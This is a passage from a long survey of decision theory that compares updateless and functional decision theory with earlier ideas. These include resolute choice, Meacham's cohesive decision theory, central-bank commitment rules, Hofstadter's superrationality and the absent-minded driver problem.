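The approaches agree when the agent has already received her benefit, but disagree when she would have received it only in circumstances that did not arise. Gauthier's earlier view would give the same answers as UDT in all six cases, as long as the agent had made the commitment in advance. He held something close to the ex ante position and then abandoned it, for much the same reason that many people refuse to pay after the coin lands tails.

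The gap narrows if she can adopt a general policy. An agent who expects many counterfactual muggings can resolve to pay in all of them. A single heads earns her $10,000, which is enough to cover her payments after a hundred tails. But if she faces only one mugging and has no related policy, she refuses.

### Does the agent need different preferences?

McClennen and MacIntosh both try to explain how a constrained maximizer could bring herself to keep an agreement when the time comes. McClennen's answer is resolute choice, in which an agent's preferences among acts can depend on the plan each act belongs to. The farmer may then prefer to return help as her part of a joint plan, although she would prefer the outcome in which she didn't. McClennen therefore thinks "constrained maximizer" may be a misleading name for her, because she chooses the available act she most prefers but doesn't rank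 acts by their outcomes alone.

McClennen distinguishes this from cases in which players already have ordinary reasons to cooperate. Suppose two players announce their choices and can keep revising them until both are satisfied, and a referee then carries them out. Neither can cheat, because the other would see the change and respond, so straightforward maximizers cooperate too. Players need resolve only when one can defect after the other has committed herself. McClennen stresses that his argument appeals to each player's own interests, not the group's.

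MacIntosh argues that without some such change in what the agent wants, Gauthier's theories recommend the same acts as the orthodox one. Before the harvest, the farmer does best to be disposed to return help, but once her neighbour has helped, she does best to lose that disposition. If a disposition is rational because of its benefits to her, it stops being rational just when she has to act on it, and the neighbour can foresee this. According to MacIntosh, Gauthier replied in correspondence that such a disposition wouldn't be the best one to have, since others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees but thinks Gauthier hasn't described a disposition that avoids the problem.

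The charge seems stronger against Gauthier's 1986 view than against his 1994 criterion, which depends on whether the farmer is better off than if she had never committed herself, not on which disposition would be best for her now. But Gauthier justifies that criterion by the benefits of deliberating with it, and the farmer has already received those benefits once the neighbour has helped. UDT avoids this difficulty because the agent evaluates her policy from the same prior before and after the harvest.

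MacIntosh also argues that Gauthier's 1994 criterion gives conflicting advice. Suppose an agent could deter a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, and she could have someone brainwash her into wanting revenge if an attack came. The brainwashing would make her life go better in expectation, so she should arrange it, but it would give her an intention that the criterion forbids. Parfit would say that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, which removes the conflict. Gauthier can't easily say this, because he introduced his theory to avoid that conclusion.

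MacIntosh himself proposes that a fully rational agent changes what she wants whenever the change would best serve her present desires. Before making a threat, she comes to want to carry it out if it fails. She can then threaten sincerely, and when she retaliates she is doing what she most wants, so she has no reason to change back. Before the toss in counterfactual mugging, she would come to want to hand over $100 if the coin landed tails. Like McClennen's agent, she would keep her money if she first heard of the game after the coin landed tails. The UDT agent pays without changing how much she values the $100.

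## Who else proposed acting on the plan one would have made in advance?

Neither resolute choice nor MacIntosh's change of desires helps someone who first hears of a problem after the predictor has acted. Other philosophers and some economists have asked whether such a person should act on the plan she would have made in advance. One line of this work began with a puzzle without a predictor.

### Satan's apple

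Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within the hour. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden. In Meacham's (2010) *Binding and Its Consequences*, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10.

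Suppose Eve is sure that taking a piece now won't affect what she does later. If she will take infinitely many others, she will have to leave Eden whether or not she takes this one. If she will take only finitely many others, taking this one won't make her leave. Either way, she gains by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 by refusing every piece, and about 0.999 by stopping after ten. Nobody predicts or forgets anything here, but choosing act by act still goes wrong because the penalty depends on the whole infinite pattern of her choices.

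Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who are causal decision theorists, accept that Eve is rationally required to take every piece. They say she lacks the ability to bind herself, meaning to commit irrevocably to a future course of action. If she could bind herself, she would commit at the start to taking only the first million pieces, say. Announcing the plan wouldn't help, because after the millionth piece the next one would still be worth having. They compare her to a series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about her interests. Each adviser should tell her to take his piece, since he can't influence the others.

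The binding would also have to be extremely reliable. If Eve still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

The three finished their draft on 31 October 2003, and the paper appeared in the April 2004 issue of *Mind*, more than five years before Dai's post of August 2009. It anticipates the problem that UDT addresses, but not UDT's solution. With transparent boxes, a CDT agent who can bind herself before the prediction will bind herself to leave the thousand in box A. If she can't, she takes both boxes. According to Greene, Arntzenius wrote in 2008 that people who would leave the thousand in the second case were "insane".

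### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham thinks the appeal to binding is an excuse. He states the appeal as the principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He objects that an agent who has the option of binding herself faces a different decision problem, and that doing well in that problem doesn't make up for doing badly in the original one.

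He compares this with a defence of CDT in a case called Death in Damascus. A man knows that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in the predicted city. Once he settles on one city, CDT favours the other. Some causal decision theorists have replied that he could let a chance device decide. This would give him an even chance of surviving only if Death can't predict the device, and a man with such a device is in a much better position than the man in the story.

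Meacham agrees that if no decision rule could save Eve, we shouldn't blame CDT for failing to. He therefore constructs one that can. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her current credences (her degrees of belief), her utilities and the acts open to her. Under cohesive decision theory, she performs the act prescribed by a strategy *S* that maximizes

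Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here *w* ranges over possible worlds, and iu(w) is the utility she initially gave to *w*. The term ic(w : S) is her initial credence in *w*, supposing that she follows *S*. In the evidential version this is an ordinary conditional probability, and in the causal version it reflects what following *S* would bring about.

Eve has no best strategy, because a plan to take one more piece is always slightly better. Meacham allows any strategy whose value is close enough to the upper limit, which here is 1. If "close enough" means within 0.001, she may take any finite number of pieces, as long as she takes at least ten. UDT1.1 would need a similar allowance, since its formula also assumes that some policy is best.

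Meacham notes that his rule permits Eve to stop at some point but doesn't require it. Awkwardly, she could apparently take every piece without ever breaking the rule, because each piece belongs to some acceptable finite plan. A resolute Eve who had picked a stopping point beforehand would have to keep to it.

Meacham's agent, by contrast, needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. When she sees two full boxes, she follows the strategy that was best by her initial credences, which under the evidential version is to leave box A. In counterfactual mugging, the strategy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, so she hands over the $100 after tails.

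### Is cohesive decision theory the same as UDT?

UDT1.1 and Meacham's rule both use a prior to rank complete policies, and use the agent's present situation only to look up which act the best policy prescribes. Meacham's policies, called comprehensive strategies, assign acts to the agent's credences, whereas UDT's assign acts to her raw input. This difference matters little for an agent who remembers what she has seen, because different observations leave her with different credences. If her initial credences match UDT's prior, the evidential version of Meacham's rule and UDT recommend the same acts in Parfit's hitchhiker, the transparent-box Newcomb problem and counterfactual mugging.

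The causal version can disagree with UDT even when there is only one agent. Meacham describes a Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. No commitment the agent could have made would have caused the prediction, so a rule that tells her to act as she would have bound herself to act, valuing those acts by what they cause, has her take both boxes. A UDT agent takes only one box, because the prediction depends on what her algorithm returns, no matter when the predictor makes it.

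The evidential version can also differ from UDT if the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. Meacham represents credences by an ordinary probability function, which is normally taken to give every mathematical truth probability 1. If the digit is one for which the agent is asked to pay, her initial credences rule out winning the $10,000, so she refuses. A UDT agent whose prior left the digit uncertain would pay. The two rules agree in the cases philosophers usually discuss, but UDT can also handle uncertainty about mathematics and about the agent's own algorithm.

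Meacham had trouble deciding which credences should count as initial. The first ones an agent ever had seem an arbitrary choice to him, since he sees no special reason to prefer them to her last. He is more attracted to "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. The choice can change what she does. Suppose an agent comes into existence already knowing what is in both boxes. If her first credences count as initial, the contents are settled and she should take both. But if the initial credences are ur-priors that leave the contents open, the evidential version has her leave A. UDT's supporters face the same difficulty in choosing a prior.

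He also considers an agent who doesn't know what her initial credences were. She averages over what they might have been and uses her current utilities in place of her initial ones. Another variant assigns a strategy to every possible agent and evaluates the strategies together using one objective prior. This is close to how UDT1.1 coordinates copies that receive different inputs.

Meacham did not fully endorse any of these rules. He lists two counterintuitive consequences, one of which is leaving the thousand when both boxes are transparent. The other involves an alcoholic who enjoys her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go. The rule evaluates a strategy as if she will follow all of it, even when she has good reason to doubt that she will.

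He gives more attention to the complaint that an agent should act on her present beliefs instead of her initial ones. He replies that the strategy takes account of what she has learned, because it assigns different acts to different credences. He adds that anyone who still insists that only her current expected utility matters is assuming the standard theory. The first part of this reply is correct, but it probably won't satisfy someone asked for $100 after tails. She can see that the strategy assigns a separate act to tails, but she doesn't see why that act should depend on money she would have received after heads.

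*Binding and Its Consequences* appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2010, but Meacham's draft is dated 20 May 2009, about twelve weeks before Dai's post, so he had already argued against the appeal to binding by then. The abstract is the same in both versions and doesn't mention the cohesive rule, so the draft's date doesn't settle whether he or Dai arrived at the rule first. Judged by its publication date, the rule is a parallel to UDT and not a precedent.

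### Dispositions and early decisions

The philosopher Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* starts from Gauthier's idea of judging an act by the disposition behind it. Fisher argues that Gauthier's 1985 and 1986 statements of the theory have important problems, and he tries to give a more defensible version. He asks what people use the notion of rationality for, and argues that his theory serves those purposes better than CDT does. He doesn't think intuitions about particular cases give a strong reason to prefer either theory.

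Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* groups Fisher's theory with Meacham's and FDT. In these theories, an agent chooses an act because agents who do well in her situation are disposed to choose it. By that standard, she should leave box A when she sees that both boxes are full, since people disposed to leave it are usually the ones who find the million. Schwarz lists Fisher's manuscript without a date, so the listing doesn't show whether Fisher wrote it before or after Dai's post.

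In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) tries to justify one-boxing within CDT. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but had come to think that "this must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". In the usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction each affect how much money the agent gets, and neither affects the other. Spohn adds a node for the decision itself, meaning the state of belief and desire that produces the agent's intention. If she decides early enough, her decision causes both her act and the prediction. A causal decision theorist should then count the prediction among the decision's effects and decide to take one box.

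Three stories about smoking show how this differs from EDT:

- Smoking causes cancer, so a rational person who wants to avoid cancer doesn't smoke.
- A gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking is harmless, so someone with the desire may as well smoke.
- The *desire* to smoke causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking. A rational person would then not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

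In the second story, an agent following EDT might refuse to smoke because smoking would be bad news about her genes, but Spohn says she should smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the third story, with the decision in place of the desire.

His account works best for Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which the scholar explicitly asks the agent to be decided by midnight. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so the agent gets her money and drinks the next day without further thought. In Newcomb's problem, however, she may hear about the boxes only after the prediction. Spohn suggests that when she deliberates she may discover that she was committed to one box all along, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He admits this may be the weak part of his account.

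With transparent boxes, the same reasoning would support leaving A if the predictor had detected an existing commitment to leave it on seeing a full box. If the agent is still undecided when she sees the million, her decision comes too late to affect the prediction, and a causal decision theorist has no reason to leave the thousand. FDT avoids this restriction because it replaces Spohn's early decision with the decision function's output, which isn't an event that has to happen before the prediction. Spohn presented a first version of the paper at a conference in April 2003, so his argument is older than its publication date suggests.

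### Testing decision theories by their results

Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist testing a drug. An experiment varies one thing and holds fixed whatever that thing doesn't cause. If we test acts, we hold the prediction fixed, and taking A adds $1,000 whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If we test decision theories, the prediction changes with the theory, because an accurate predictor responds to what an agent using that theory will do. Agents whose theories recommend leaving A then get about $1 million in both versions.

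Greene thinks we should test decision theories by how well their followers achieve their goals. He argues that if we held everyone's goals fixed and removed all differences in ability, belief and luck, it would be strange for being rational to hold someone back. To remove the effects of false beliefs, he stipulates that the agent's credences match the objective chances. His test doesn't count every correlation between acts and good outcomes in a theory's favour. When a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer, for example, neither an agent's act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the condition, so the best theory lets her enjoy smoking. Greene also excludes problems that reward people just for holding a named theory, because we could invent such a problem to favour any theory.

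Schwarz doubts that one-boxers do better overall. In his problem Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in box B if she has detected that the agent would take *two* boxes in Newcomb's original problem, and otherwise leaves it empty. Everyone should take both boxes here. If they do and the demon is right, someone who would take one box in the original problem gets $1,000, and someone who would take two gets $1,001,000. Greene's exclusion doesn't seem to rule out this case, because the demon responds to what the agent would do, not to the theory the agent holds.

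Suppose both predictors are right 99% of the time. A policy of taking one box in Newcomb's problem gains $979,000 on average there and loses $980,000 in the Revenge, so it is better only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. An agent who ranks whole policies by her prior must count both problems. If she initially thought the Revenge more likely, she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even after learning that she faces it. A reader replied to Schwarz that everyday life often rewards people for being trustworthy, whereas demons like his are rare. That seems plausible, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend partly on which predictors an agent is likely to meet.

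### Rules and discretion in monetary policy

Since the 1970s, economists had studied problems in which the predictors are ordinary people. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each date than by following a rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Once people have built there, the government's best option is to pay for flood defences, and people build because they can foresee this.

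Their better-known example concerns inflation. In a simplified version, people set wages according to the inflation they expect, πᵉ. If actual inflation π turns out higher, output rises above its normal level by the difference. The central bank would like zero inflation and output 2 points above normal, and it tries to minimize

loss = π² + (π − πᵉ − 2)²

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output relative to normal | Loss |
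|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 16 |

Once people have set wages, the bank does best by choosing π = (πᵉ + 2)/2. If they expect zero inflation, its best choice is 1%. People who understand this won't expect zero, because their expectation matches the bank's choice only at 2%. At that rate the bank gets inflation without any extra output, and its loss is 8. If people could rely on it to choose zero, its loss would be 4. A bank that sees people expecting zero is like the agent who sees a full box B. Surprise inflation corresponds to the extra thousand, and people will rarely expect zero from a bank known to inflate by surprise.

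Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to bind policymakers through institutions that made policy rules slow and difficult to change. They suggested that a legislature could pass rules that took effect only after two years.

In 1999 Michael Woodford proposed the "timeless perspective", in which a central bank follows the rule it would have committed itself to at a date far in the past. He developed the idea in his 2003 book *Interest and Prices*. Suppose that people have set this year's wages expecting zero inflation. If the bank worked out the best plan from today onwards, it would choose 1% inflation this year and zero from next year on, because this year's expectations can no longer change. But if it made a new plan next year, that plan would also begin with 1%. Under the timeless perspective, the bank chooses zero this year as well.

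The rule can take account of what has happened since that date. In the standard model, inflation today depends partly on the inflation people expect next period, and temporary rises in costs can push it up. The bank then follows

πₜ = −(λ/κ) × (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the gap between output and its efficient level, λ is the weight the bank gives that gap, and κ is how strongly the gap affects inflation. A bank making a new plan would leave out xₜ₋₁ in the first period, because nothing it does now can change what people expected last period. A bank that takes the timeless perspective keeps the term. After a temporary rise in costs, it holds inflation slightly below target for a while even though costs have fallen again, because the expectation that it would do so helped restrain inflation when costs were high.

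This rule is the same whether or not the bank really made a commitment long ago, or even existed then. Woodford was therefore using a hypothetical earlier standpoint ten years before Dai, for a similar purpose. But his bank influences expectations through its record and public statements, so the theory doesn't need anything like a prediction that depends on an algorithm's output. The bank also benefits from credible restraint year after year, whereas someone who pays after tails in a single counterfactual mugging never gets anything back.

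The bank's gain also depends on whether people believe it will follow the rule. If they still expect 2% inflation when it first chooses zero, output falls 2 points below normal and the bank's loss is 16, twice what it would have been at 2% inflation.

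## Why does superrationality recommend cooperation?

Gauthier's constrained maximizers have to recognize one another before they can cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) that strangers should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if all they know about one another is that they are rational. He called players who reason this way superrational. The argument first appeared in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, which the book reprints.

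### Twenty letters

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to reply with a single letter, C for cooperate or D for defect. He treated each reply as a move against each of the other nineteen players, and the magazine paid the winnings. A player earned the following from each opponent.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| Defect | $5 | $1 |

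If everyone cooperated, each player would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95. Hofstadter told his friends not to consult anyone and to try to get as much money as possible, not to beat the others.

Fourteen players defected and six cooperated. Each cooperator earned $3 from each of the other five cooperators, for a total of $15. Each defector earned $30 from the cooperators and $13 from the other defectors, for a total of $43. Given what everyone else did, a cooperator would have earned $39 by defecting.

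Several defectors gave the usual argument that defecting pays more whatever the others do. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, known for showing that cooperative strategies do well when the dilemma is repeated, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would feel better about it, another player cooperated because he didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector, and a third tossed a coin.

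Hofstadter had expected most players to cooperate, and to do so for better reasons than these. He concluded that nearly all his friends had missed the critical step, and wished his letter had stressed the players' rationality more. The result is poor evidence for or against superrationality, because hardly anyone reasoned that way.

### Why rational players would choose alike

The argument his friends missed runs as follows.

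1. All the players face the same situation and decide by reasoning alone.
2. If reasoning settles what to do, it gives every player the same answer.
3. So either all rational players cooperate or all of them defect.
4. Each player gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so each should cooperate.

Hofstadter compares the players to two schoolchildren who each divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, although neither influences the other. If one of them first writes 49 and then corrects it, she changes her mind about what the other child has written, but the other child's answer stays the same. Hofstadter would therefore cooperate even if the other players' replies were already in sealed envelopes.

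The players also need to know that the others reason like this, that the others know it too, and so on. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf devised a dilemma that shows what can happen when they aren't quite sure. Twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Superrational players all hold back. But a player who thinks each of the other nineteen will independently hold back with probability r should press unless r¹⁹ is above 1/10, which requires r to be above 88.6%. Hofstadter noticed that a player who wavers slightly, and assumes that the others are like her, will infer that they are wavering too. This gives her more reason to press, so assuming that others think alike can undermine cooperation as well as support it.

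### When the best answer is a probability

Superrational players may also randomize. If two players with the payoffs above each cooperate with probability p, each expects

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

Each player's expected payoff rises from $1 to $3 as p, the probability of cooperating, goes from 0 to 1, so they should cooperate for certain. But if a lone defector got $9 instead of $5, that payoff would be 1 + 7p − 5p², and the players would do best by cooperating with probability 0.7, which would give each an expected $3.45.

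In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, no certain answer is any good. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to anyone who replies, provided that exactly one of them does. They may not contact one another or agree to share the prize. If reason tells all twenty to reply, nobody wins, and nobody wins if it tells them all to stay silent. If each replies with probability p, the chance of exactly one reply is

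20 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = 19p, so the best p is 1/20.

| Probability that each player replies | Chance that someone wins |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16.5% |
| 5% | 37.7% |
| 10% | 27.0% |
| 50% | 0.002% |

Each player should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular face comes up. This gives her a 1.89% chance of winning, worth about $18.9 million on average.

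A player who rolls badly is strongly tempted to reply anyway. If the other nineteen keep to the plan, she would win with probability 0.95¹⁹, or 37.7%. But if it is rational for her to reply after a bad roll, it is rational for the others too, and all twenty reply. Hofstadter says that someone who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. For people who doubt their willpower, he suggests a button that rolls the die and acts on the result automatically, though he thinks superrational players wouldn't need it. His view is close to resolute choice, and he published it seven years before McClennen's book.

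In the same column, Hofstadter announced a real lottery with a prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries. Readers could claim as many entries as they liked. He later estimated that about 10,000 people had thought seriously about it. Each should have rolled a die with 6,667 faces and sent in one entry if the right face came up, which would have made the expected prize nearly $520,000. Instead, over 2,000 people wrote in, and some claimed so many entries that the prize was effectively zero. Hofstadter didn't count the 1,133 who claimed a single entry as cooperators, since a cooperator would almost certainly have rolled a losing number and sent nothing.

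### Earlier arguments from symmetry

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the central argument back to Anatol Rapoport's *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966) and a 1977 article by the philosopher Lawrence Davis. Rapoport did not press the argument strongly and later supported a different solution. Davis was more committed to it, and *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) reports that he defended a version in 1977 and again in 1985. Howard made the argument exact by replacing the players with programs that can recognize their own copies.

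Lewis identified the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem in 1979. Martin Gardner, one of Hofstadter's twenty friends, also compared the two problems before defecting "with a sigh of regret". The sealed envelopes make the similarity clear because their contents, like those of the opaque box, are already fixed. Fourny (2017) accordingly groups superrationality with one-boxing, in contrast to standard game theory, which treats an agent's choice as independent of the past. But treating the two problems as the same doesn't by itself favour cooperation, since a two-boxer like Lewis will defect.

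Lewis's calculation of how alike the players have to be can be repeated for Hofstadter's payoffs. If an opponent makes the same choice as the agent with probability s, an EDT agent compares

- cooperate: 3s
- defect: s + 5(1 − s)

She cooperates if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. This is much higher than the threshold for Lewis's prizes, so with payoffs like Hofstadter's, the players have to be fairly alike for her to cooperate.

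### Equal reasoning and linked choices

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this kind of argument the fallacy of the twins. He accepts that two rational players will choose alike, but denies that either would match *whatever* the other chose. If defecting is rational, a rational opponent defects, and an agent who cooperates makes a mistake that her opponent does not. Binmore adds that if the players' choices were correlated, they would not be playing a prisoner's dilemma, because the players in that game choose independently.

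Hofstadter's comparison with arithmetic gives this objection some support. A child can't make 49 correct by wanting both answers to be 49, but Hofstadter's player works out what reason recommends by asking which shared answer would pay her more.

A cooperator can reply that Binmore assumes his conclusion. He calls cooperation irrational because defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. This comparison holds the opponent's choice fixed while varying the agent's own, and Binmore and the cooperator disagree about whether to hold it fixed. The point about definitions doesn't settle much either, since the players still have to choose, whatever we call their game. This reply seems right, but the cooperator still needs a reason to let the opponent's choice vary with her own.

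Hofstadter's columns suggest two reasons without separating them. When he asks how far his choice informs him about the others' choices, he is reasoning like an evidential decision theorist. When he writes that the logic that leads one player to cooperate has already led the others to do so, his reasoning is closer to FDT. He remarks that his letter "did not allow choice; it demanded reasoning". *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a LessWrong discussion, says this remark contains the core insight of timeless decision theory, which is that people can reason about their own decision routines and notice that others have similar ones.

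A theological example shows why the choice between these reasons matters. Howard cites the philosopher A. J. Ayer's Calvinist, who abstains from sin in order to *have been* saved. If God chose whom to save without regard to their conduct, but gave the saved a virtuous character, the Calvinist's abstaining is only evidence that he was saved. An EDT agent might abstain for that reason, while an FDT agent would not. If God chose by predicting what each person would decide, the FDT agent would have a reason to abstain too.

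Another objection is that the reasoning is circular. Hofstadter calls his solution "a benign circle of logic", because the more convinced a player is of her answer, the more certain she should be that others will give it too. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a principle of acyclicity that blocks paradoxical self-referring reasoning, and uses it to discuss the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem. FDT may face a similar difficulty, since its agent reasons about the output of a calculation she is still carrying out.

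### Dependency equilibria

Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, modifies Nash equilibrium by letting the players' acts be correlated. Each player's acts are then judged by their expected payoffs conditional on performing them. A probability distribution over combinations of acts is a dependency equilibrium if every act with positive probability has at least as high a conditional expected payoff as any of that player's other acts. For acts with probability zero, the conditional payoffs are calculated from distributions that approach the equilibrium while giving every combination some small probability.

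In Hofstadter's two-player game, suppose that both players almost always cooperate, and that when one defects, the other almost always does too. Cooperating is then worth about $3 and defecting about $1, so joint cooperation is an equilibrium. Joint defection is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each player cooperates half the time and their choices match with probability 5/7, so either act is worth about $2.14. To reach cooperation, the players still have to pick the equilibrium that is best for both, which is the last step in Hofstadter's argument.

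Correlation between the players' choices would not be enough on its own to recommend cooperation. In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, players may act on related signals, but each player's choice must be best for her given her signal, with the others' behaviour held fixed. She therefore defects in the prisoner's dilemma whatever her signal is.

Spohn's equilibria also need an explanation of the correlation. According to *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper on the concept, the players can believe that a common cause influences them both without believing that either's act causes the other's. The paper also considers the objection that acts in a decision model are outside interventions, which would cut them off from any common cause. Spohn includes the agent's own decision in the causal model, as he later did for Newcomb's problem.

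### Shared rationality or a shared computation?

An FDT agent cooperates with her exact twin. To do so, she needs to believe that they compute the same function, but she doesn't need to believe that either of them is rational. Two copies of a badly designed program compute the same function, while two excellent reasoners who use different methods might not.

This makes a difference in mixed groups, which Hofstadter's definition of superrationality doesn't cover because it applies only when everyone is superrational. Suppose that k of his twenty players, including the agent, compute the same function, and that the rest will defect regardless. The agent gets 3(k − 1) dollars if her function returns "cooperate" and $19 if it returns "defect", so she cooperates only if k is at least 8. An FDT agent who knew how Hofstadter's friends reasoned would have defected.

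FDT also applies when the players' positions aren't symmetric. It covers Newcomb's problem, even though the predictor doesn't face the agent's choice between boxes. Suppose instead that two copies of an agent have different roles. The first can pay $1 to give the second $3, and the second can pay $2 to give the first $5. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. If a copy is equally likely to have either role, a policy of paying in both is worth $2.50, the average of $4 and $1. Refusing in both is worth nothing, and paying in only one is worth at most $1.50, so the policy version of FDT has both copies pay.

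Apart from his remarks about the die, Hofstadter gives no rule for how a player's act should depend on what she observes. Suppose the letters in the Platonia dilemma were numbered from 1 to 20. Agents who shared a decision function and a way of breaking ties could all adopt the policy of replying only to letter number 1. One of them would then be certain to win, and each would have a 5% chance before opening her letter, compared with 1.89% using the die. An agent who opens letter number 2 knows that she will get nothing, but under UDT1.1 she still stays silent. In counterfactual mugging, the agent is the only player, so an argument from symmetry can't settle whether she should pay.

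## What did the absent-minded driver debate show about planning and acting?

In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a problem in which one person has to coordinate with herself, without a predictor or a twin. A driver is going home on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and the second to her home. If she takes neither, she sleeps at a motel at the end of the road. The exits look the same, and when she reaches the second she won't remember whether she has passed the first. She gets 0 for the first exit, 4 for home and 1 for the motel.

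Game theorists call the driver's condition absentmindedness, an extreme form of imperfect recall in which a single path through the decision tree can enter the same information set more than once. She therefore has to follow the same instruction at both exits.

If the instruction has to be definite, she should always continue, which is worth 1. An instruction to leave would take her off at the first exit, for 0. She can do better by tossing a biased coin at each exit. If she continues with probability p each time, her trip is worth

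V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

on average. This is highest at p = 2/3, where it comes to 4/3. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, who replied to Piccione and Rubinstein in the same journal issue, called this choice planning-optimal.

### Second thoughts at the exit

Suppose first that the driver has no coin to flip and plans to continue at every exit. When she reaches an exit, she thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, since her plan takes her past both. Leaving is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 and continuing is worth only 1, so she wants to leave. Yet she knew before setting out that she would reach an exit and reason this way.

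She has the same trouble with a coin. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at an exit she gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein held this belief fixed and asked which p would now be best if she used it from here on:

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

The first bracket is the value of the trip from the first exit, and the second is its value from the second. The total is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for her original plan. But a driver who used 1/3 at both exits would average only 1 per trip, less than the 4/3 she would average under her original plan.

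Her belief is also out of date as soon as she switches. If she continues with probability 1/3, she should give the first exit a probability of 3/4, and the same calculation then favours p = 1/2. If she keeps repeating it, she approaches p = 4/9, where she has no further reason to switch. That plan is worth about 1.19, which is less than the plan she started with.

### Holding the other exit fixed

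Aumann, Hart and Perry objected that this calculation lets the driver's choice at one exit control her choice at the other. They thought she should decide only about the exit in front of her. Let b be the probability of continuing that she chooses now, and c the probability she expects to use at the other exit. As Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, sets out, she is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + c), and her expected payoff is

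U(b) = [b(4 − 3c) + c(4 − 3b)] / (1 + c) = (4b + 4c − 6bc) / (1 + c)

She should continue for certain if c is below 2/3 and leave if it is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, every choice of b is worth 8/5. She knows that she will reason the same way at both exits, so b must equal c, which is possible only at 2/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry called a choice that passes this test action-optimal. Here it is also the best plan, so the driver has no reason to change her mind.

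The test treats the driver's two choices like the strategies of two players in a Nash equilibrium. The economist Itzhak Gilboa made this explicit by replacing her with two people who have the same payoffs. Chance decides which of them comes to the first exit, and neither acts more than once, so nobody has anything to forget. If they continue with probabilities b and c, each expects

½ × b(4 − 3c) + ½ × c(4 − 3b) = (4b + 4c − 6bc) / 2

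Only the denominator has changed, and it doesn't affect which b is best. The symmetric equilibrium is therefore 2/3 again, and now its value is 4/3, the same as the plan's. Gilboa's game also has a better equilibrium, in which one player always continues and the other always leaves, for an average payoff of 2, but the driver can't take on these two roles because she can't tell the exits apart.

Action-optimality has some weaknesses as a guide. At the equilibrium the driver is indifferent between all her options, so she has no particular reason to toss the 2/3 coin. Schwarz asks how she could then be certain of tossing it at the other exit. If she has no coin, neither continuing nor leaving is action-optimal, because expecting to do either gives her a reason to do the other. The best plan is still to continue. According to Schwarz, Aumann, Hart and Perry dismissed this case as "uninteresting",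 and Piccione and Rubinstein reasonably replied that this was no solution.

In his unfinished draft, Schwarz also claims that no choice is action-optimal if the first exit leads to another motel worth 1. This seems to be a mistake, because the gain from continuing is then proportional to 3 − 6c, which is zero at c = 1/2. That is also the best plan for this version.

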